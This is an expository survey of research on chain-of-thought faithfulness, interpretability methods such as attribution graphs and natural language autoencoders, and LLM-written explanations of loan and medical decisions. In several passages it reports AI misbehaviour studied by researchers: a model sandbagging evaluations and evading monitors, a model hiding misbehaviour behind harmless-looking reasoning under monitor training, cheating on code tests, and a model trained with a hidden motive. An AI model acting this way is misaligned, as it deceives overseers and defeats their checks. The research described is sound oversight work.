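Even if some steps affect the answer, a reader has to work out which ones. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this on small Qwen3 models solving maths problems. They stopped a chain of thought before and after each step and generated 50 continuations from each point. The importance of step $a$, given the text $s$ before it, is

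$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V$ is the share of continuations that reach the model's original answer without the step already in place, and $Q$ is the share with it.

In a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks look similar, the first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second, which led the model to a wrong sign, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

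Du and colleagues then asked LLM judges to pick out the important steps from the text. Capable judges did better than a simple baseline, but scored far below the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a judge specially for the task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but only a little when it was right. Human judges might do better or worse.

The measure gives high scores to steps that the model might not have written, so some necessary steps look unimportant. In the triangle problem, a model that has written "169" will almost always write "13" next. Adding "13" therefore barely changes the chance of reaching 30, and its score is close to zero, even though the final sum depends on it.

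Du and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode on, in which it writes a much longer chain of thought. The share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards was 61%, compared with 24% when the mode was off. They take this to mean that thinking mode helps mainly because the model has effectively solved more problems before it starts to write. But every continuation they counted included the reasoning that followed, so a model that reliably works out the answer as it writes would produce the same figure.

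### Research that depends on chain of thought

To find out how often researchers treat chain of thought as an explanation of how a model works, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers about it from April 2024 to June 2025. They used GPT-4o to classify, from excerpts, how much each paper relied on it as an explanation. In 21.7% of the papers, a central claim depended on the chain of thought showing how the model works. Most of these papers used the chain of thought this way in their method, for example to diagnose a model's errors. In 3.1% of all the papers, the claim concerned safety or readiness for use.

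The share was higher in some high-stakes fields, at 14 of 35 papers on medicine and 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, but close to the overall rate in law and finance, at 3 of 13. A system in the medical papers might, for example, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and present a series of reasoning steps as the explanation. Barez and colleagues didn't test whether the chains of thought in these papers were faithful. Their survey shows how many claims would fail if they weren't, and the researchers recommend that such papers report a test of faithfulness.

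An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and justifies it with standard medical reasoning, a doctor can check that justification. But the same justification would mislead an engineer who needs to stop the model from copying.

Another reply is that people also give reasons that differ from their real ones, so it is unfair to expect more from a model. Barez and colleagues answer that investigators can question people and compare their accounts with documents and other evidence. They also point out that researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations, whereas nobody has a comparable right to inspect a doctor's brain.

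### Monitoring with an incomplete text

A chain of thought can help catch misbehaviour even if it doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring it can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. If an agent writes that it will invent a blood test result because its search failed, the hospital has good reason to block the action. The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

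Omissions in the chain of thought also make monitoring harder. Gema and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna, a 2026 model, look for answers that followed a user's preference. Reading the chain of thought clearly helped it when the preference was in the user's message, but not when the preference came through a tool.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports a small experiment on about 30 reasoning texts. It compared whether each text acknowledged a hint from an authority with how far changing the model's activations restored its answer. The correlation was almost exactly zero. It was 0.58 among the nine cases in which the hint had changed the answer, but with so few cases this could easily be chance.

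Newer models may be harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection and could sometimes evade monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and in its other tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. A hospital that reviewed Sol's chains of thought would still need to retest its review process before switching to Astra.

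### Training models to reason faithfully

Rewarding a model for chains of thought that look honest can make its stated reasoning more misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a monitor found harmless. The model learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. More promising methods reward a measured link between the reasoning text and the answer, or change how the model learns from its rewards.

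Jia and colleagues take the second approach. They treat faithfulness as a question of how information flows from the prompt $P$ to the chain of thought $C$ and on to the answer $A$. One of their requirements is that once someone knows the chain of thought, the prompt should add almost nothing about the answer:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

A chain of thought explains how a model reached its answer only if the prompt adds no further information about the answer once the chain of thought is known. A hint that changes the answer without appearing in the chain of thought violates this requirement. The chain of thought must also contain enough information to determine the answer, and changing it must change the answer.

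In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model writes its reasoning and an answer, and training adjusts its parameters to make rewarded outputs more likely. In one of four variants that Jia and colleagues tried, the answer's tokens can use the prompt only through the chain of thought while the software calculates this adjustment, so training no longer strengthens the direct path from prompt to answer.

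They tried these variants on models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to repair faulty code and could cheat by writing a table of the answers that the visible tests expected. The chain of thought revealed such cheating more openly after the new training than after ordinary training. In some settings, the models also became less likely to follow wrong hints.

The researchers checked their measures of information flow on the two models from their hint test, in which Qwen3-8B did better than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. Measures based on uncertainty about the answer and on the answer's sensitivity to each token ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but one of the other measures ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. With only two models, a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. This training also can't guarantee that people will understand the reasoning.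 Young cites research showing that models can encode information in reasoning text in ways people can't read, so the text could carry all the information from the prompt to the answer without explaining it to anyone.

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to pass one faithfulness test also helps it pass others. Their framework, FaithMATE, generates several chains of thought for a question, scores them with one test, and trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring one, in some runs by contrasting it with the lowest-scoring one. They used three small models, two sets of questions, and two kinds of test: those that corrupt the chain of thought and those that remove knowledge from the model.

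Training on one text-corruption test improved the score on another in only about two-thirds of comparisons. A model could, for instance, become more sensitive to inserted mistakes without becoming more stable under rephrasing. A good score on one test of faithfulness therefore doesn't rule out failure on another.

Sun and colleagues recommend training on the knowledge-removal test because its benefits carry over more consistently. The advantage is small when measured by how often scores improved. Training on that test improved the text-based scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), and training on text-based tests improved the knowledge-removal score in 40 of 48 (83%). A better argument for their recommendation is that the gains from text-based training varied widely in size. Depending on the text-based test used, they were between about 23% and 83% of the improvement from training on knowledge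 removal directly. Even the direct improvement was small, at roughly 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.03 on the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more general objective of training models so that their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour across many inputs. Developers can correct a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. In Matton and colleagues' hiring example, where GPT-3.5's explanations left out gender although it affected the choice, developers could train the model to disclose gender's influence or to stop using gender. An employer should want the latter. The employer would still have to test the model by swapping genders again, because training for consistency has made some experimental models more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, as Pres and colleagues note.

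## Can explanations be read from the model's internal computation?

Even when a model is trained to describe itself more consistently, people still have to rely on its own words. Researchers with access to the model's internal activations can instead study the ones that led to its answer, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. In the verapamil case, they might find that the model never linked the drug to the patient's heart rate, or that it did but the heart failure entry had more influence on the answer. The advice would be the same in both cases, but the developer would need to fix a different fault in each.

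### Splitting an activation into features

An activation can contain thousands of numbers, and few of them seem to have a single clear meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (the units that produce these numbers), so it stores concepts as overlapping patterns across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to separate them. It rewrites an activation as the sum of a few patterns, known as features, from a large dictionary. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, describe it in two steps:

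$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b), \qquad x' = W_{\text{dec}}\,h$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $h$ lists how strongly each feature is present, and $x'$ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's pattern. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which pushes the network to use only a few features.

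For example, suppose an activation has just two numbers, (1.2, 1.6), and the dictionary has three features: "pregnancy" (1, 0), "high blood pressure" (0, 1) and "pre-eclampsia" (0.6, 0.8). The first two features rebuild the activation exactly at strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. "Pre-eclampsia" alone also rebuilds it exactly, at a strength of 2.0, so this penalty is lower and training favours that solution. If the model had represented the two conditions without connecting them, the autoencoder's output would show a diagnosis that the model never made.

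Training doesn't name the features, so an LLM usually reads the passages in which a feature is strongest and writes a label. Tatsat and Shater also tried another method on Google's small Gemma-2B model, with a dictionary of 16,384 features. They asked the model to define the word "X", strengthened one feature at the position of "X", and let the model write the definition. For feature 471, the definition was about credit and financial risk. For feature 2691, which they also list as related to finance, it was "to give, yield, or produce". One of their top features for financial text has a label about cholesterol-lowering drugs.

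*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that different teams mapping the same model found different features. A feature researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. When researchers used features for practical work such as lie detection, they generally did no better than with simpler methods.

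Single neurons may be easier to read than the theory of superposition suggests. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023, Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B, is roughly 90%, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%. Even a complete list of meanings wouldn't explain an answer because, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out, neurons may do something quite different in combination.

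### Dallas, Texas, Austin

An attribution graph shows which features fed which others on the way to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in a companion paper. It has five steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement model that imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its neurons.
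2. They run a prompt through it, copy the original model's attention patterns, and add "error nodes" for whatever the replacement gets wrong.
3. Starting from one output token, software calculates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the token, and drops the weak links.
4. The researchers group features with related meanings and label the groups.
5. They suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

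The last step matters most, because until then the graph describes only the replacement model.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It might have memorised the whole fact, or it might first have worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the role of the "Texas" features, the researchers suppressed them and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento".

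They also suppressed other groups of features. Without the "Dallas" features, the model named the capitals of other states, and without the "say a capital" features, it completed the sentence with something other than a capital. These results are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. A feature's label alone can't provide this evidence because it describes which texts activate the feature, not how the feature affects the output.

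### How the model adds 36 and 59

Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other works like a memorised addition table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two gives 95.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also made a graph for the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation was correct that 6 and 9 determine the last digit, but the graph contains an estimate of the total instead of the carrying it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

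The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one academic reference, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The features for a journal founded around 1960 and a volume number ending in 6 led it to 1995. When the researchers replaced the entry for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9.

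### Tracing a diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the method on medical questions. In one, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked for one other symptom to check for, Haiku's answer was visual disturbances.

The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but features for it were active. The pregnancy features did the most to activate them, followed by the blood pressure features. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition, including visual problems. A second group of features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

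Haiku also wrote in its rationale that the symptoms strongly suggested pre-eclampsia. A doctor could have read this without any internal analysis. The graph and the intervention added evidence that the diagnosis had influenced the model's choice of question.

In another case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles. Haiku suggested asking about chest pain and wrote that the answer would significantly change how urgently he needed further evaluation. Features for a heart attack and related conditions contributed to this suggestion, but they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis, or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it. This rationale would probably look as trustworthy to a doctor as the one about pre-eclampsia.

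Lindsey and colleagues call the pre-eclampsia case a proof of concept with textbook symptoms, and warn that it doesn't remove the need for medical experts. They got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. Some interventions worked only when the researchers made features several times stronger than usual, which suggests that the graphs were missing part of the mechanism. The graphs also didn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) began to address this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

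Each graph explains one token and takes considerable human work, so tracing a whole referral letter this way would be impractical. Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can make these graphs for a Claude model.

### Turning an activation into text

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a method that produces text instead of a graph. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second copy, the reconstructor, receives only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and teaches the reconstructor to rebuild activations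 more accurately from the text.

The score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt one, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of all the activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If the average squared error is 0.3 with the reconstructor and 1.0 when guessing the average, the score is 0.7. The versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

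These figures compare lists of numbers, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the text are true or that the text covers 70% of the model's reasoning. A fact that matters to a patient might account for very little of the variance. The method also reads only one layer, so it can miss information in other layers.

Two details of the training show that the score depends little on insight into the model. Before the joint training, both copies are trained on summaries of ordinary text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote without seeing any activations. This typically raises the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, so describing the input is enough to reach about half of the final score. In some early runs without this preparation, the score rose even as the verbaliser's text became garbled.

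The verbaliser's text can also contain errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were common and didn't become rarer with training. Statements were more reliable when they described the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred for several neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, therefore recommends reading the text for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

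### From "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some of the text by intervening in the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The verbaliser's text for the line break between the two already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme in advance. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in this text, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. With $\Delta$ as the difference between the two, they changed the model's activation at the line break to

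$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The change succeeded about half the time. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house", though some of the new lines were odd.

The edit might have produced this result simply because the edited text contains "mouse", which could push any sentence towards that word, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a reward for even numbers, and Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they pushed its activation in a random direction. But small details of the prompt could change the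 model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The verbaliser has also helped to find a fault in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the verbaliser's text mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the text mentioned the language well before the model used it.

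The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. The search tested their idea because it could have found none, but the best test of whether these examples caused the problem would be to train a version of the model without them.

### Does the text describe the activation or only identify it?

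Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a text description can't show that the description is true. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The second could then be removed, or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the reconstruction score.

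Changing a description can change the reconstruction, as "mouse" did. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that a phrase raises the score if it moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and a false phrase can do that too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true statements from the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the pattern was noisy. All of those statements were about the input, so the experiment didn't test statements about what the model was doing with it.

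Šekrst and Geld are right that a good reconstruction score isn't proof. The original paper doesn't treat it as proof either, and supports its case studies with other evidence. In one, Opus used a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed this. Lindsey and colleagues had already found "rabbit" features at the same line break in Haiku, which gives the rhyme example some outside support. These checks support specific statements in individual cases, but they don't establish that the verbaliser's next text will be reliable.

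The objection is strongest for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests as tests. It found these signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Making prompts more realistic tended to reduce the signs. Šekrst and Geld argue that this shows a difference in activations between tests and real use, but not that the difference is a belief about being tested. They note that it could instead represent an artificial-sounding prompt.

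In another experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, so they knew the right answer. An AI agent investigating the model identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's text is therefore useful for generating ideas. But the agent still failed at least 85% of the time, so an auditor who finds nothing shouldn't conclude that a model has no hidden motive.

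Šekrst and Geld suggest splitting each text into a part that identifies the activation and a part that claims to explain it. They suggest treating the explanatory part as a hypothesis until an intervention supports it. A hospital could test many ordinary claims by changing the patient's record, as the developer did in the verapamil case.

### Monitoring language models at Barclays

Banks have also shown interest in internal analysis. Golgoon and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models with applications to the financial services industry*, studied compliance tasks but left to future work the search for a complete mechanism for one of them. Risk.net's topic page *Artificial intelligence* describes a research system at Barclays that flags LLM-based agents that are about to do something risky. In October 2026, Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat of Barclays discussed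 their monitoring method in the podcast *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026).

Tatsat and Shater's 2025 paper shows how features can serve as alarms. For a bias alarm, they wrote sentences containing prejudice about loan applicants and noted which of Gemma's features were consistently active. They then calculated what share of all the active features in a new text came from this group, and flagged texts above a threshold. They report five examples, shortened here:

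| Loan text | Mentions gender | Share of "bias" features | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mother, irregular income, high risk | Yes | 41% | Yes |
| Men repay more responsibly than women | Yes | 40% | Yes |
| Refused because female entrepreneurs often default | Yes | 36% | Yes |
| Stable job, good credit score, approve | No | 28% | No |
| Assessed on income and debt ratio | No | 25% | No |

All three flagged texts mention gender and neither of the others does, so the alarm may be detecting references to women rather than prejudice. Testing an unprejudiced sentence about a woman, such as "she has a stable job and a good credit score", would have helped distinguish the two. The neutral texts also score at least 25%, which suggests that many of the "bias" features respond to loan texts in general. Because the alarm checks the wording rather than the decision, it could miss a neutrally worded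 refusal that penalised an applicant for their address.

Their second alarm was meant to reduce hallucinations. If two finance features made up less than 20% of the total activity, the system retrieved official documents before answering. They demonstrated it with a question about filing deadlines for Form 8-K, which US companies use to report major events. The answer with retrieval was more detailed and cited a source, but the answer without it already gave the general deadline of four business days. Low activity in finance features may show that a model isn't treating a question as financial, but a confident false statement about finance could still activate them strongly.

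The researchers also used features to change the model's output. They asked Gemma-2B to rate how positive or negative statements about companies' finances were, then strengthened feature 471, "credit risk". The number of "very positive" statements it rated correctly rose from 654 to 953, and accuracy improved in every category. This is the largest of these tests, and it shows that the feature affects the ratings. But the researchers compared the altered model only with the unaltered one. Strengthening an unrelated feature, or asking the model to take a credit risk perspective, would have shown how much the choice of feature mattered.

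A bank could use these alarms only on a model whose activations it can see, such as one it has downloaded and runs on its own computers. The same applies to natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic has released for several open models. These autoencoders generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so using them to read every step of a long agent log is impractical.

### From a feature label to a usable reason

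Suppose a bank's LLM refuses a loan and its "credit risk" feature is strongly active. Giving the applicant "credit risk" as the reason would help them no more than telling them they missed the minimum score. The bank would have to find out which facts in the application activated the feature, suppress the feature to see whether the decision changed, and work out what the applicant could do differently. It could do the first and last more directly by changing facts in the application, but that wouldn't reveal the feature's role in the decision.

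A readable model built from features has the same weakness. Tatsat and Shater trained a decision tree to predict from news headlines whether a share price would rise or fall. The tree's branches are easy to follow, but they depend on features with labels such as "names of places or locations". An investor would still need to know which place the headline mentioned and why it mattered.

For a clinician, "Pre-eclampsia features active" is less useful than a sentence explaining that the model asked about vision because the patient is pregnant and her blood pressure is 162/98. The clinician can check both facts and decide whether the question makes sense. Today an interpretability specialist has to write that sentence and run the experiment that supports it.

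Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford plans to automate some of this work. According to Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*, the project will let experts in safety-critical fields question an AI agent about the internal computations behind a model's answer. A doctor could then investigate an answer without learning to read a graph, but would have to trust the agent's account.

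## Can a language model explain another system's decision?

One way to use a language model as an explainer is to ask an AI agent to report on another model's internal computations. In a simpler arrangement, used for the refusal letter described earlier, a predictive model makes the decision, a classical method such as SHAP computes the reasons, and a language model puts them into words for a particular reader.

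### From a risk score to a paragraph

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built such a system using a public dataset of 32,581 consumer loans. One applicant was 34, earned $92,000, rented a home and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a venture. The predictive model estimated a 94% chance of default.

The software calculated SHAP and LIME values, averaged them, and gave Phi-2, a small language model, the four largest averages and their directions, along with the applicant's details. Phi-2 wrote a fluent paragraph that attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income, home ownership status and plan for a venture loan.

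| Factor | Computed effect on the risk score | Effect according to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | Raised it |
| Venture purpose | −0.072 | Raised it |
| Income | −0.057 | Raised it |
| Age | −0.009 | Raised it |

Three of the four factors in the paragraph had lowered the risk score. The paragraph also omits the loan amount, which counted almost three times as much as any other factor. Age wasn't among the four drivers, so Phi-2 probably took it from the applicant's details. Pratama and Tseng suggest that general assumptions about credit, such as that young borrowers and new ventures are risky, overrode the figures. An applicant who believed the paragraph might reapply with a different loan purpose, although asking for a smaller loan would probably help more.

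Errors can also enter before the LLM writes anything. Across the dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important factors but ranked them differently, and LIME's top factor ranked eleventh under SHAP. The four "drivers" in a prompt therefore depend partly on the choice of method. On average, the top four factors also made up only 72% of an applicant's SHAP total, so the prompt left out the other 28%.

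Even a correct attribution can mislead. A previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 factors because the loan grade, an internal rating, already reflected it. A letter that cited the grade would describe the model accurately, but the applicant wouldn't learn that an old default had affected the grade.

Pratama and Tseng also worry that income raised the score for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, which they compare to a coin flip. This may not be a fault, since a low income should raise the risk and a high one should lower it. They would have to recompute one applicant's values several times with different background samples to find out whether the direction is unreliable for that person.

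### How often is the wording wrong?

One paragraph from a small, old model can't show how common such errors are. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, had five LLMs explain 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education. Each prompt listed the three factors with the largest SHAP values. The researchers then measured how often the text gave the right value for a factor, the right direction (its sign) and the right rank. The formula is the same for all three:

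$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j:\,x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta_{x_j,\,x_j^*}$$

Here $n$ is the number of factors, $m$ is the number for which the text gives no answer, $x_j$ is the answer in the text and $x_j^*$ is the correct answer. The term $\delta$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The formula gives a sign accuracy of 1/4 for the four factors in Phi-2's paragraph. Omitting the loan amount doesn't lower this score, so omissions need a separate check.

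| Model | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

These percentages are per factor, and a letter usually gives several. If errors occurred independently and each letter gave three factors, about 4% of Claude's letters and 16% of GPT-4.1's would reverse the direction of at least one. At that rate, a lender that sent 10,000 letters written by Claude would misinform about 400 people. Newer models may do better.

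In 86% of the sign errors, the explanation presented a favourable factor as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In their German credit data, for example, having no checking account counted in the applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described it as favourable.

Some models also invented facts. GPT-4o mini told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few. The two Mistral models told students who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past. The experiment's design encouraged the Mistral models' error, because the researchers had assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of failure above 10%. For a third of these students, all three main factors were favourable, and the true explanation was that the threshold was strict.

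Such errors can affect one group more than another even if the LLM does not use group membership. In the employment data, having one to five years of experience was favourable, but GPT-4o mini described it as unfavourable in 37 of 39 cases. Women were twice as likely as men to have that much experience. As a result, 37% of women and 70% of men received explanations that correctly described the most important factor as favourable or unfavourable.

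Another reason Claude's texts differed between groups was that some stated that gender and race had played no role in the decision. When the prompt included the race of law school applicants, this statement appeared for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. The texts had a 250-word limit, and those with the statement covered fewer details of the applicant's record. Removing race and gender from the prompt almost eliminated these statements, but it didn't stop the weaker models from reversing signs.

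### Adding background knowledge

Many readers need more than a list of factors. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that lets a developer add plain names for the factors, descriptions, background on the task, a language and a type of reader. The package sends these to GPT-4o with the SHAP values and chart. It also includes a standing instruction that explains the chart's symbols, because ChatGPT had confused the average prediction with the prediction for the person whose case was being explained.

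The researchers tried it on a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. For one patient, the text correctly reported that a high level of the enzyme GGT had added 0.20 to the prediction. It then suggested that alcohol might be the cause. This is medically reasonable, but the dataset contains only laboratory results and demographic details, so the model's prediction couldn't have depended on the patient's drinking. A patient could easily take the remark as one of the model's reasons.

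Five laypeople rated how understandable the explanations were on a five-point scale. Their average rating was 1.55 for the charts alone, 2.64 with a generic ChatGPT text and 3.28 with the contextual one. Two doctors gave higher ratings throughout and preferred shorter text. Nobody tested whether the seven participants had understood the explanations correctly.

*RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a system in which two models separately predict diabetes from the same patient data. The first is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and LIME computes the reasons for its prediction. The second, MedRAG, is an LLM that retrieves background knowledge from medical documents and justifies its own prediction. In the version tested, a "selector" shows MedRAG's justification only if the two predictions agree.

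That justification explains MedRAG's prediction, not the forest's. MedRAG can also rewrite the LIME values in plain language. That text would describe the forest, but the selector doesn't use it.

Agreement between the forest and MedRAG is also weak evidence that they are right. The forest was right for 75% of patients and MedRAG for 71%, and they agreed on 82%, so both were right for about 64% and both wrong for about 18%. More than a fifth of the justifications shown would support a wrong prediction.

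In the published example, both correctly predicted that a woman had diabetes. LIME's main factors were her glucose, body mass index and age, whereas MedRAG relied on glucose alone. It compared her reading of 187 with a prediabetes range of 110 to 125, which applies to fasting patients. The dataset's readings were taken two hours into a glucose tolerance test, when the usual threshold for diabetes is 200. MedRAG cited real documents, which made its faulty argument look well supported.

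### Comparing a transaction with similar ones

Fraud analysts often want to know why one payment received a higher risk score than others like it. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, let ordinary software choose the comparison. It finds the ten most similar past transactions whose scores differ from the target's by at least 0.2. For each factor $k$, it then subtracts the average SHAP value in those $K$ transactions from the value in the target:

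$$\Delta\phi_k = \phi_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\phi_{jk}$$

In an invented example, the amount adds 4.5 to the target's score and an average of 4.2 to the others, while the customer's recent spending adds 2.0 to the target's score and subtracts an average of 0.5 from the others. The contrasts are 0.3 for the amount and 2.5 for recent spending. Recent spending therefore explains more of the difference between the target and the others, even though the amount contributes more to the target's score.

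An LLM, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes the diagnosis and must attach an evidence number to each claim. Fixed rules then check the format, the evidence numbers and the stated limitations. If the text fails, the LLM gets one more attempt.

Dou and Cao ran the workflow 900 times on simulated payments, and every diagnosis passed. They also ran the same LLM 900 times with the same question and files but without the workflow. Only 16 of these runs used comparison transactions that met the rules, and none attached evidence numbers. In one run, the LLM compared a payment scoring 0.93 with others that averaged 0.93, so it explained why the score was high and not why it differed.

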